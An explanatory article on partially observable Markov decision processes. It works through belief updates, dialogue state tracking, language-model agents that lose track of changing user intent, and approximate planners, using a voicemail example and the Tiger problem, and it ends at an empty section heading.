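# POMDP agents under false observations and learned rewards: tracking hidden user states and choosing actions

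## Acting on a state that cannot be seen

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the state of the world it acts on. The idea comes from operations research. In 1973, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* addressed how to control a system that moves randomly among a finite number of internal states when the controller sees only outputs that depend probabilistically on those states. Its worked example was machine maintenance. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought these methods to artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their motivating case was a robot that has a map of an office building's corridors but sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner.

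In a conversation, the hidden state is what the other person wants. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reported that speech recognisers gave the wrong answer 20–30% of the time on non-trivial tasks, and that their confidence scores did not reliably identify the errors. One telephone travel system heard a caller's name as "Athens in Akron", then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. Typed text removes the acoustic errors, but the user's intent is still hidden because people leave things out of their requests. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give an assistant built on a language model weighted guesses about the user's intent, and at each turn it weighs whether to act or to ask. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026),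 the hidden state is again the user's intent, which can change between turns as the user adds or revises a detail.

### A voicemail system with two hidden states

In 2007, Jason Williams and Steve Young described a POMDP that is nearly as small as possible but keeps the full difficulty of acting on a hidden state. A user listens to voicemail messages, and after each one the system has to find out by voice whether to save or delete it.

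The *state*, written $s$, is whatever the outcome of a decision depends on. Here it is the user's wish about the current message, "save" or "delete". The *actions* are to ask the user, to save the message, or to delete it. A *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ after action $a$. This probability depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" in the name means. Asking does not change the user's wish. Saving or deleting brings up the next message, which the user wants to keep with probability 0.65 and to delete with probability 0.35, the same probabilities as for the first message.

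After each action the system receives an *observation*, here the recogniser's output. The *observation function* $Z(o \mid a, s')$ gives the probability of each observation $o$ for the last action and the true state. A *reward* $R(s, a)$ scores each action in each state. The last part is a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted total equals the total reward an agent would expect if its run ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

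| Action | User wants | Chance of output "save" | Chance of output "delete" | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | save | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | same message |
| Ask | delete | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1 | same message |
| Save | save | 0.5 | 0.5 | +5 | next message |
| Save | delete | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | next message |
| Delete | save | 0.5 | 0.5 | −20 | next message |
| Delete | delete | 0.5 | 0.5 | +5 | next message |

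The even odds in the last four rows mean that the output after a save or a delete carries no information. The recogniser errs more often with users who want "delete", and the penalty for deleting a message the user wanted is twice the penalty for keeping one the user did not. The system does not observe its rewards, even when it has just lost 20 points, and has only its own actions and the recogniser's outputs to go on.

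### The belief and its update

Since the system cannot read the state, it keeps a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and observed. This distribution is the *belief*, $b$. With two states one number is enough, the probability of "save", which starts at 0.65. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid a, s') \, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

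The sum on the right uses the old probabilities to predict how likely each state is after the action. The factor $Z$ then corrects the prediction, raising the probabilities of states that make the observation likely and lowering the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation and only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look alike. An agent that is equally likely to be in any of those three tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. Prediction spreads the probability along the row. The agent then does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and the belief over the four cells becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east and still no goal, it is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent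 is now probably at the east end, though it has seen nothing that distinguishes the three plain cells.

The prediction step is easy to forget because in some problems it leaves the belief unchanged. In the voicemail system, for example, asking a question doesn't change the state, so only the correction step updates the belief during questioning. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted prediction, an error that corrupts the belief whenever an action can change the state.

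In Williams and Young's sample dialogue, the user wants to save the message and says so every time, but the recogniser gets the first answer wrong. The last two columns give the average immediate reward of saving or deleting at that point, $15b-10$ and $5-25b$, where $b$ is the belief in "save".

| System's action | User says | Recogniser's output | Belief in "save" | Saving now | Deleting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
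| (start) | | | 0.65 | −0.3 | −11.3 |
| Ask | "save" | "delete" | 0.347 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Ask | "save" | "save" | 0.586 | −1.2 | −9.6 |
| Ask | "save" | "save" | 0.791 | +1.9 | −14.8 |
| Save | | | 0.65 (next message) | | |

In the first update, the initial beliefs of 0.65 in "save" and 0.35 in "delete" are weighted by how likely each kind of user is to produce the output "delete". A user who wants "save" produces it with probability 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.65 is 0.13. A user who wants "delete" produces it with probability 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.35 is 0.245. The belief in "save" is therefore 0.13 out of 0.375, or 0.347. Each later "save" output multiplies the odds in favour of saving by 0.8/0.3, about 2.7. Because of the one wrong output, the system asks two more questions before it correctly saves the message. The total reward for the three questions and the correct save is 2 points.

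### Why the belief can replace the history

After three questions, the system would have gained nothing by also consulting the full record of its actions and observations, called the *history*. The future depends on the past only through the present state, so the history can help only by showing what that state is likely to be, and the belief already holds that information. Updating the belief requires only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. The belief also determines the average reward of an action, $r(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, and the probability of each next observation. Two histories that end in the same belief therefore have the same prospects. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) states that an optimal policy and its values depend on the history only through the belief. In the voicemail system, one "delete" and two "save" outputs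 about the same message leave the belief at 0.791, whatever their order.

The system has to keep the whole distribution, though, because the most probable state alone doesn't determine the best action. That state is "save" at both 0.586 and 0.791, but the system does better to ask at the lower probability and save at the higher one. Separate probabilities for each part of the state aren't always enough either. Solinas and colleagues imagine two cells that may each contain an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is full. Under another, both are full or both are empty. Each cell is full with probability one half under either belief, but an action rewarded only when both cells are full is worth trying only under the second.

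Most agents built on language models store their raw history and never compute a belief. In a sense, they have all the information. But Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that such an agent may respond differently to two transcripts that imply the same belief, because the transcripts can differ in wording or order and the model may react to the difference. They propose a separate module that computes the belief and passes only that to the language model. One of the tasks they tested it on was the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens, imperfectly, for a tiger behind one of two doors before it opens one. The voicemail system is a variation of this problem.

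### Policies, values and the guarantee

A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every belief (or, equivalently, for every history). Its *value* at a belief is the total discounted reward that an agent following the rule can expect from there on. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write it as the reward of the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the observations that may come:

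$$V^{\pi}(b) = r(b, \pi(b)) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, \pi(b)) \, V^{\pi}(b_o)$$

Here $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

The second term makes questions worth asking, as the voicemail example shows. For a single message, ignoring discounting, saving at once is worth −0.25 on average, while asking one question and then obeying the answer is worth −0.83. A system limited to one question should therefore not ask it. A system allowed up to three questions can do better. It asks once and saves if the output is "save". If the output is "delete", it asks again and deletes only on a second "delete"; otherwise it asks a third time and follows that output. This policy earns 1.84 on average with a user who wants "save" and loses 2.36 with one who wants "delete". Weighted by the probabilities of those two cases, 0.65 and 0.35,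 the average is about +0.37. The sample dialogue is one path through this policy. A policy that may go on asking does a little better, but it also saves when the probability that the user wants "save" is 0.791, because saving then is worth 1.9 and another question, even with the best possible continuation, is worth about 1.5.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe the planning problem as one that starts from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves, together with a reward. If the transition model, the observation function and the reward are right and the planning is exact, no other policy earns more reward on average. This guarantee applies only to the average, and an optimal policy will still delete some messages that users wanted.

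Of these conditions, exact planning is the one designers most openly give up. According to Young and colleagues, the states, actions and observations of even a moderately sized dialogue system can each number more than $10^{10}$, so real systems rely on approximations. Transition models can also be wrong, for instance about how often users change their minds. The other two conditions are harder to check because a system that violates them can still compute beliefs and values that look normal.

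Planning on beliefs assumes a truthful observation channel, meaning that observations arrive with the probabilities in the observation function. In effect, it rewards the agent for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, but explain that it is sound when the model is correct, because the belief then matches how often each state actually occurs and the reward on beliefs is the true expected reward. Without a correct model the argument fails. Suppose the voicemail system reaches a belief of 0.791 that the user wants "save", but only half of the dialogues that reach this belief come from such users. Saving then has an expected reward of 1.9 under the model, but its actual average reward is −2.5. Such a mismatch can arise without anyone intending it. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation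 Perturbations*, use the term *nominal model* for the one the designer planned with, and list calibration drift and sensor damage among the reasons why the deployed system may differ from it. An adversary who chooses what the agent observes can do more harm than drift. For conversational assistants, the observation function is largely a model of how people talk, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues claim only that the solution of their POMDP is optimal with respect to that user model.

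The other is a correct reward. The designers chose the figures 5, 10 and 20 to represent what matters to the user. Suppose that for some user an unwanted message left in the mailbox is a serious breach of privacy, and deserves a penalty of 30 where the designers wrote 10. At a belief of 0.791, saving is then worth −2.3, but the system still saves the message. The belief can be accurate even so, because the update doesn't use the reward. The system never observes its rewards, so no later output reveals the mistake. Designers can instead estimate the reward from people's choices or ratings, but that estimate can be wrong too.

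## Tracking what the user wants

The voicemail system tracks a single fact about its user. The designer of a larger assistant has to decide which facts belong in the hidden state, and the assistant then has to update a probability for every combination of those facts while the user waits for a reply.

### The goal, the last utterance and the history

In their review, Young and colleagues divide the state of a dialogue system into three parts. The user's *goal*, $g$, is what the system must find out to do its job, such as a cheap Chinese restaurant in the east of town. The last *user act*, $u$, is what the user really said in the latest turn, which may differ from the recogniser's output. The *dialogue history*, $h$, records anything else that matters later, for instance whether the user has already confirmed the area. The belief update then needs four separate models:

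$$b'(g',u',h') = \eta \, P(o' \mid u') \, P(u' \mid g', a) \sum_{g} P(g' \mid g, a) \sum_{h} P(h' \mid g', u', h, a) \, b(g,h)$$

$P(o' \mid u')$ describes the recogniser's errors. $P(u' \mid g', a)$ is the *user model*, the probability that a person with goal $g'$ would respond to the system's last action $a$ with $u'$. $P(g' \mid g, a)$ describes how goals change during the conversation, and the last model describes how the record grows. The factor $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

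With this split, engineers can measure recogniser errors on recordings and estimate the user model from transcripts, without needing examples of every goal under every kind of noise. Context can also correct the recogniser. In *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager*, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues describe a user who says "Yes". The recogniser may not be able to tell agreement from acknowledgement, but after the question "You want Chinese food?" the user model makes agreement more probable. The voicemail system combines both models in one table, where the values 0.8 and 0.7 reflect recogniser errors and the user is assumed to always say exactly what they want.

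### When the exact update is too slow

Each new variable multiplies the number of states. *Using Particle Filters to Track Dialogue State* (Williams, 2007) describes a telephone system that helped callers restore a failed internet connection. Its state had 19 variables, such as whether the modem had power and whether the caller had entered the right password. Most of them had only two values, yet there were about 40 million combinations. With exact updates, callers would have waited between 13 and 48 seconds for each reply.

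One remedy is to avoid listing goals the user hasn't mentioned. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues) describes a tourist information system that starts with one group, or *partition*, containing every possible goal and all of the probability. When an utterance mentions a bar, the system splits off the goals that involve bars. The new partition gets 0.4 of the probability, a figure the designers wrote into the system's description of the town, and 0.6 stays with the rest. Goals in the same partition share their probability until the user says something that separates them, so the system updates only a few partitions.

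In the sample dialogue, the user asks for a restaurant, but the system mishears "hotel" and asks about hotels twice more. By the fourth turn the two are about equally probable, so the system asks the user to choose, and on its seventh turn it recommends a Russian restaurant. It recovers without a special repair procedure because the correct interpretation gains probability each time the user repeats it, although a real caller might have hung up before then.

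The number of partitions grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue, so the system has to merge the improbable ones. Young and colleagues warn that one merging scheme can discard a probable value if its probability is spread over many partitions. The system also treats the goal as fixed for the whole dialogue, so it can only treat a change of mind as a series of recognition errors. The main alternative to partitions is to track each part of the goal separately, which covers every value but drops many of the links between parts. For example, a system might treat food and area as unrelated given that the user wants a restaurant, even though most restaurants are in the centre of town.

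For his broadband system, Williams chose a *particle filter*, which replaces the full distribution with a limited number of random samples. For each sample, or particle, the filter draws a value for every variable from the old belief and uses the transition models to draw the next values. It then weights the particle by how probable the latest observation would be if those values were true. The sum of the weights behind a value gives its new probability. In simulated dialogues, 1,000 particles came close to the exact update:

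| | 1,000 particles | Exact update | Hand-written flow chart, no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 94.8% | 96.1% | 77.8% |
| Average length in turns | 19.5 | 17.9 | 76.8 |
| Response time in seconds | 3.5–3.8 | 13–48 | 0.91–1.4 |

Williams found that the filter could fail when it used few particles. An early recognition error could make the true value of a variable so improbable that no particle represented it. When a completely reliable network test later contradicted every particle, all the weights fell to zero and the filter could no longer update. He fixed this by setting a small minimum probability for every value.

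Tracking with partitions or particles requires someone to supply the four models. In *Word-Based Dialog State Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Henderson, Thomson and Young (2014) instead trained a recurrent network to map the recogniser's output directly to the dialogue state. They noted that trackers trained to predict the state directly had recently outperformed those built from a model of how users and recognisers produce the data. But the network has no separate user model, so an engineer who learns that callers have started to answer differently can't correct one table and has to find new dialogues and retrain the network.

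### The user model is the likelihood

In the factored update, an observation changes the system's belief about the goal only through the first two terms, the recogniser's errors and the user model. The user model therefore determines which way each answer moves the belief, and how far. If the user model is wrong, even a perfect recogniser won't make the belief right.

In the voicemail system, some people who want to keep a message will say "don't delete it", and a recogniser that listens only for "save" and "delete" will often pick out "delete". Suppose one in five users who want to keep a message answer this way every time the system asks. The recogniser then outputs "delete" for them with probability 0.7, the same as for someone who says "delete". The designers assumed that everyone who wants to keep a message says "save", for which the recogniser outputs "delete" with probability only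 0.2.

| "Delete" outputs in a row | System's belief in "delete" | Actual share who want "delete" | Expected reward for deleting | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.557 | −3.7 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.670 | +1.7 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.711 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.724 | +4.7 | −1.9 |

After two "delete" outputs, the system gives "save" a weight of 0.65 × 0.2², or 0.026, and "delete" a weight of 0.35 × 0.7², or 0.1715, so its belief in "delete" is 0.868. But real users who want to keep the message produce two "delete" outputs with probability 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7², or 0.13. The weight for "save" should therefore be 0.65 × 0.13, or 0.0845, and the belief in "delete" only 0.670. The three-question policy from the previous section deletes the message at this point. The expected gain under the system's belief is 1.7 points, but the policy loses 3.3 on average.

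Asking again doesn't help, because the same people keep giving the same misleading answer and the system counts each repetition as new evidence. Its belief climbs towards certainty, but the true probability never passes 0.73, and deleting is only worthwhile above 0.8. If the designers anticipate this habit, they can add the user's way of answering to the hidden state, and the belief would then follow the third column.

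The benefit of a user model is less clear with real people than the theory suggests. Keizer and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated dialogues at each of several error rates, and success rates were much higher with a user model in the belief update than without one. They then used the same model to re-rank the recogniser's guesses in 779 turns recorded with real users, which raised the accuracy of the top guess only from 74.9% to 75.3%. They attribute the small gain to the recogniser, which offered an average of only 1.4 guesses per turn, leaving little to re-rank. Simulated users may also have been more predictable than real ones.

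Systems that use a language model to talk to people can still depend on an explicit user model. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses a particle filter to track weights that describe what the user values, and uses the language model only to turn the next comparison into a readable question. The filter assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their value to the user. If someone picks the first option because it came first, the filter still updates the weights as if the choice reflected their tastes.

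### Agents that keep the transcript

Most agents built on language models keep the transcript instead of a belief. In ReAct, a common design, the transcript holds the agent's thoughts as well as its actions and their results. *BED-LLM* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing informative questions, reports that when a model is asked for its current belief, the answer often conflicts with what the user has already said.

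*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), mentioned in the previous section, measures how much this lowers accuracy. It defines an intent as a task and its details, such as finding a restaurant in New York. Between turns, the user can reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to a related task. The researchers used each existing benchmark problem as the last turn of a conversation and worked backwards to invent the earlier turns, so that the benchmark's own checker could score the final answer. Each kind of change happened twice, which made seven turns in all. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the nine models tested, when the model got the whole problem at once and when it got the conversation.

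| Model | School maths (200 problems) | Database queries (100) | Web search (100) | Software repair (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.1 used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files, and failed to finish, so its score of zero is weak evidence about how well it tracks what the user wants. DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed 200. The maths column is the better test because the sums are easy.

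New and revised details did little harm on their own. On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 96% when users only revealed details and 97% when they only revised them, but 87.5% when they switched tasks. The researchers also asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent at the end of each turn. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Losing track of intent explains only part of the loss. When the researchers restated the correct intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn, its score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given the complete question. The rest of the loss seems to come from old material in the transcript, which distracts the model even when it has the right request.

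Corrections can also come from the environment, and agents sometimes ignore those too. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a text simulator. One agent sees a knife on the table and keeps looking for a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases and probed the agent's belief at three moments by adding a yes/no question to the transcript and comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They subtracted the scores for the same question without the transcript to remove any general leaning towards "yes". Before the action, the agent leaned neither way. After the action but before the result, it held a strong and wrong expectation. The result moved the belief slightly towards the truth, but the belief was still wrong, which they call *belief inertia*. When they added a description of the true state to the transcript, the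 belief became correct and the agent succeeded more often, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the right facts.

Wang and colleagues' remedy has the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it observes, and then update a short description of the situation. Success rates rose by about 10 percentage points on average in small models trained to do this, but only by about 3 points in DeepSeek V3.2, which was just given instructions in its prompt. The agent also used fewer tokens per task, because the description replaced the long transcript. This method suits a simulator with accurate text feedback, where the agent should always revise its beliefs to match what it observes. In the voicemail system, observations can be false, so one "delete" output should lower the belief in "save" only from 0.65 to 0.347. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or ambiguous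 feedback could make their agent's beliefs unstable.

Reinforcement learning can make an agent less responsive to what the user tells it. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis, with a reward only for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 61%. When the researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown", the untrained model lost 10.75 points and the trained one only 5.5. The trained model also kept its first judgement more often (92.8% against 78.7%). Final accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. They suggest that a model that can't use answers earns no extra reward for asking good questions, so training does little to improve either skill.

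Developers often shorten the transcript to save space, which is another way an agent can lose track of what the user wants. *U-Fold* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on simulated customer-service tasks. With GPT-4.1 on one set of retail tasks, an agent that read its full transcript scored 72.2, while one that worked from repeated summaries scored 46.1. The summaries dropped details that mattered later and lagged behind changes in what the user wanted. The U-Fold agent, which stores the full record and writes a new summary after every user message, scored 73.0, only slightly better than reading everything, but with a much shorter context. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep only its estimate of task progress and the observations it would need again. It completed 81% of tasks across eight environments, well above earlier agents that kept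 everything. They call what the model keeps a belief state, but note that it is not a probability estimate over hidden states, so it can record that the user mentioned deletion but not a 0.653 probability that the user meant it.

### A Bayesian filter outside the language model

Chattopadhayay and Halder propose a separate module called the Belief-State Engine, a short program that stores the transition and observation probabilities as tables and runs the exact belief update after every step. It writes the resulting probabilities into a prompt, together with a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards. The language model replies with one action and starts afresh at the next step. Their main theorem is that the model and the engine together form a policy on beliefs, so two transcripts with the same belief lead to the same choice probabilities, but it does not guarantee that the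 choices are good.

They tested this with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem. Listening correctly identifies the safe door 85% of the time and loses 1 point. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points. After two readings that agree, the belief that the door is safe is 0.97, and the expected value of opening it is about +6.7. They compared the engine with an agent that saw only the latest observation and one that kept its own belief as a written summary, over 40 games each.

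| | Latest observation only | Belief in prose | Belief from the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: found the safe door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Tiger: average times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Tiger: average discounted reward | −12.0 | −12.0 | +3.1 |
| Network attack: average discounted reward | −5.4 | +7.9 | −2.8 |

Like the agent with no memory, the agent with the written summary opened a door on its first turn in every game. Its belief had a Brier score of 0.500, against 0.234 for the engine. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But a fifty-fifty guess also scores 0.500, and the experimenters recorded any summary without usable numbers as fifty-fifty. The agent may therefore have scored 0.500 only because its summaries contained no usable numbers.

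The 38-to-32 advantage on Tiger is also less secure than it looks. In a separate test of 25 games, the same engine found the safe door in 21 (84%), and its average reward was −9.2. On the network task, where six machines could each be vulnerable or secure, the three agents' rewards varied too much to separate them. The prose summary was nominally ahead on both reward and Brier score, but it behaved less consistently than the engine across transcripts that implied the same belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to compare the engine with six rivals but could afford only these two. One of the four they left out was the ordinary agent that reads its full transcript, which is the design most people use. Their results support providing exact probabilities in a two-state problem, but leave open whether this beats that ordinary agent.

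Another option is to train the language model to update the belief itself. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a small Bayesian program works through artificial conversations, updating its belief after each answer and picking the most informative question. Llama-3.1-8B then trains on a record of those steps, either the actions alone or the actions with the beliefs written out. The program isn't needed at run time, but the language model can only learn the user model that the program assumed.

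In both of the engine's experiments, the designers of the simulated world set its probabilities, so the engine could use them. No such set of known probabilities exists for a person. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest treating uncertain probabilities as hidden variables too, which makes the belief much larger, and they state that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong. The engine flags any observation that has zero probability under its model. The people who say "don't delete it" would never trigger that flag, because the designers' model assigns a positive probability to every output those people produce.

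## Computing a policy and knowing what its guarantee covers

Even with an accurate belief, the voicemail system needs a rule for when to stop asking questions and act. The rule must compare the penalty for asking another question with the possible benefit of the answer. For a single message, this calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

### The best policy for one message

The optimal value of a belief, $V^*(b)$, satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

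$$V^*(b) = \max_a \left[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_o) \right]$$

This is the earlier equation for the value of a fixed policy, except that the agent now takes the best action at every belief. *Value iteration* starts from a rough estimate of $V^*$, computes the right-hand side with it, and uses the result as the next estimate. If the discount factor is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most that factor.

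Suppose there is no discounting and only one message, so the dialogue ends when the system saves or deletes it. Let $b$ be the system's belief that the user wants to save the message. If the system can't ask questions, its expected reward is $15b-10$ for saving and $5-25b$ for deleting. The value of $b$ is the larger of the two, which is −0.25 at the starting belief of 0.65.

If the agent may ask one question, the natural plan is to ask and then follow the output. With a user who wants "save", this plan earns an average of −1 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20, or −1. With a user who wants "delete", it earns −1 − 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5, or −0.5. At belief $b$ the average is $-0.5-0.5b$, or −0.825 at 0.65. The plan beats acting at once only for beliefs between about 0.22 and 0.61, so at 0.65 acting at once is better.

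Allowing a second question changes that. If the first output is "save", the belief rises to 0.832 and saving is worth 2.48. If it is "delete", the belief falls to 0.347, where deleting is worth −3.67 and asking again is worth −0.67. The first question is therefore worth −1 + 0.625 × 2.48 − 0.375 × 0.67, or about +0.30. This value rises to +0.37 with up to three questions and to about +0.55 with no limit. The optimal policy asks as long as the belief in "save" is between roughly 0.14 and 0.75. Starting from 0.65, it saves the message if the first output is "save" and deletes it if the first two outputs are "delete". Otherwise, it asks again.

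If a plan fixes its responses to observations in advance, its value is linear in the belief, because it is the average of what the plan earns with each kind of user, weighted by the belief. With two states, each plan's value is a line, and the optimal value at any belief is the highest of these lines. With more states the lines become planes, and researchers call them *α-vectors*. A planner can store the α-vectors, each labelled with the first action of its plan, and at run time take the action whose vector is highest at the current belief.

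### Why exact planning fails

The number of plans makes computing a policy hard. In the one-message problem, a plan is to save, to delete, or to ask and then follow a further plan that depends on which of the two outputs comes back. There are 2 plans with no questions, 6 with at most one, 38 with at most two, 1,446 with at most three, and more than two million with at most four. Most are never the best at any belief, so a planner can discard them. But Ross, Izadi and colleagues note in *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions* that even a two-state POMDP can need an exponential number of α-vectors after this pruning.

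Other exact planning methods face the same difficulty as value iteration. Chattopadhayay and Halder summarise known results showing that exact planning is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite and undecidable when it is infinite. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method avoids exponential time on such problems. Undecidable means that no algorithm can settle, for every POMDP, exact questions such as whether some policy reaches a given value. Discounting helps in practice because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing. A planner can ignore everything beyond a sufficiently distant step and still come arbitrarily close to the optimum, given enough time.

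### A shortcut that assumes the uncertainty will go away

QMDP is one of the fastest approximations to compute. It solves the problem as if the state were visible, then averages the resulting action values over the belief. This amounts to assuming that the agent will see the state after its next action.

In the one-message problem, a system that knew the user's wish would earn 5. QMDP therefore values a question at 4 (the 5 minus the penalty of 1 for asking), whatever the belief. Saving is worth more than 4 only when the belief in "save" is above 0.93, and deleting only when it is below 0.04. Two "save" outputs in a row bring the belief to 0.930, just below the unrounded threshold for saving, so the system asks a third time. It repeats questions like this with every user because QMDP assumes that the next answer will reveal the user's wish with certainty, and no answer does.

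| Policy for one message | Average number of questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Save at once | 0 | −0.25 |
| Ask exactly once, then follow the output | 1 | −0.825 |
| Ask up to three questions | 1.6 | +0.37 |
| Ask while the belief is between 0.14 and 0.75 (optimal) | 1.7 | +0.55 |
| Ask while the belief is between 0.04 and 0.93 (QMDP) | 5.6 | −1.2 |

QMDP makes few mistakes about the user's wish, but the penalties for its questions make it do worse than a system that never asks. At the start, it estimated its value at +4. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) points out that QMDP's value is an upper bound on the true value, so it is useful for measuring how much another policy might be missing, but not for predicting performance.

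In other problems, QMDP asks or looks too little because it assumes the state will become known whatever the agent does, and so assigns no value to gathering information. Pineau and Gordon, in *POMDP Planning for Robust Robot Control*, simulated a nursing robot that had to find an elderly person and deliver a reminder. The person wandered at random and tried to move away when the robot came into view, and the robot could sense the person only from within two metres. The robot found the person in 35% of trials with QMDP, and in all trials with a planner that accounted for continuing uncertainty.

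### Planning for the beliefs that matter

That planner was *point-based*. Such a planner picks a limited set of beliefs and keeps one α-vector for each, instead of computing the value at every belief. At each chosen belief, an update goes through the actions, finds the best stored vector after each possible observation, and combines these vectors into a new one. Since the number of vectors stays fixed, the update takes polynomial time. Each vector also gives a value for the beliefs between the chosen points. Pineau and Gordon's robot problem had about 625 states, and their planner solved it within half an hour using 128 beliefs.

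Williams applied the same kind of planner to a simulated travel-booking dialogue with 1,944 states, using 500 beliefs. He compared it with a system that kept only one guess about the user's goal and replaced it whenever the recogniser produced something new. As he raised the recogniser's error rate, both systems did worse, but the POMDP policy's lead grew.

The guarantee for a point-based planner depends on how far any reachable belief can be from the nearest chosen one. If that distance, summed over the states, is at most $\delta$, the error is at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is weak. In the full voicemail problem with a discount factor of 0.95, choosing 101 beliefs spaced one percentage point apart gives $\delta = 0.01$. The rewards span 25 points, so the bound is 100, which is the total a system would collect if it handled every message correctly without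 asking any questions. In practice these planners do far better than the bound, so its main use is to show where to add points, which is how Pineau and Gordon's planner chose its beliefs.

SARSOP, a widely used point-based planner, gives a more useful guarantee. It concentrates on beliefs the agent would reach under a good policy, and it keeps lower and upper bounds on the optimal value. When it stops, the gap between the bounds is the most its policy can lose from the starting belief on that particular problem. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes SARSOP as the usual reference for small and medium problems, though it needs all the probabilities written out, while many rivals need only a simulator. According to *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), its policy may not be optimal at beliefs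 outside the region it explored. A user whose behavior is improbable under the model could well push the belief there.

### Planning during the conversation

*Online* planners compute only the next action, starting from the current belief. The best known is POMCP. It draws a possible state from the belief, simulates a series of actions and observations from there, and uses the resulting reward to update a running average for each action it tried. In choosing what to simulate, it favours actions that have done well so far, but it also retries neglected ones in case their early results were unlucky. After thousands of simulations, it takes the action with the highest average.

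POMCP-style planners have an asymptotic guarantee. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) proves for its own variant that, in a discrete POMDP with suitable settings, the estimated value converges in probability to the optimal one. This result doesn't bound the error after the few seconds a user will wait. The paper's second planner has a finite-time bound, but its computation grows so fast that it can look only a few steps ahead.

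Online planners simulate most branches of the search tree only a few times, so the worst error anywhere in the tree is almost always large, and older bounds on the loss depend on that worst error. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, change the policy only gradually between rounds and prove a bound that depends on the average error instead. Their method did considerably better than current online planners on a helicopter emergency that needed about 150 steps of planning. Hardware also helps, and *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) reports a planner at least 20 times more efficient than an earlier parallel one. These methods still depend on a correct simulator.

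### Controllers and learned policies

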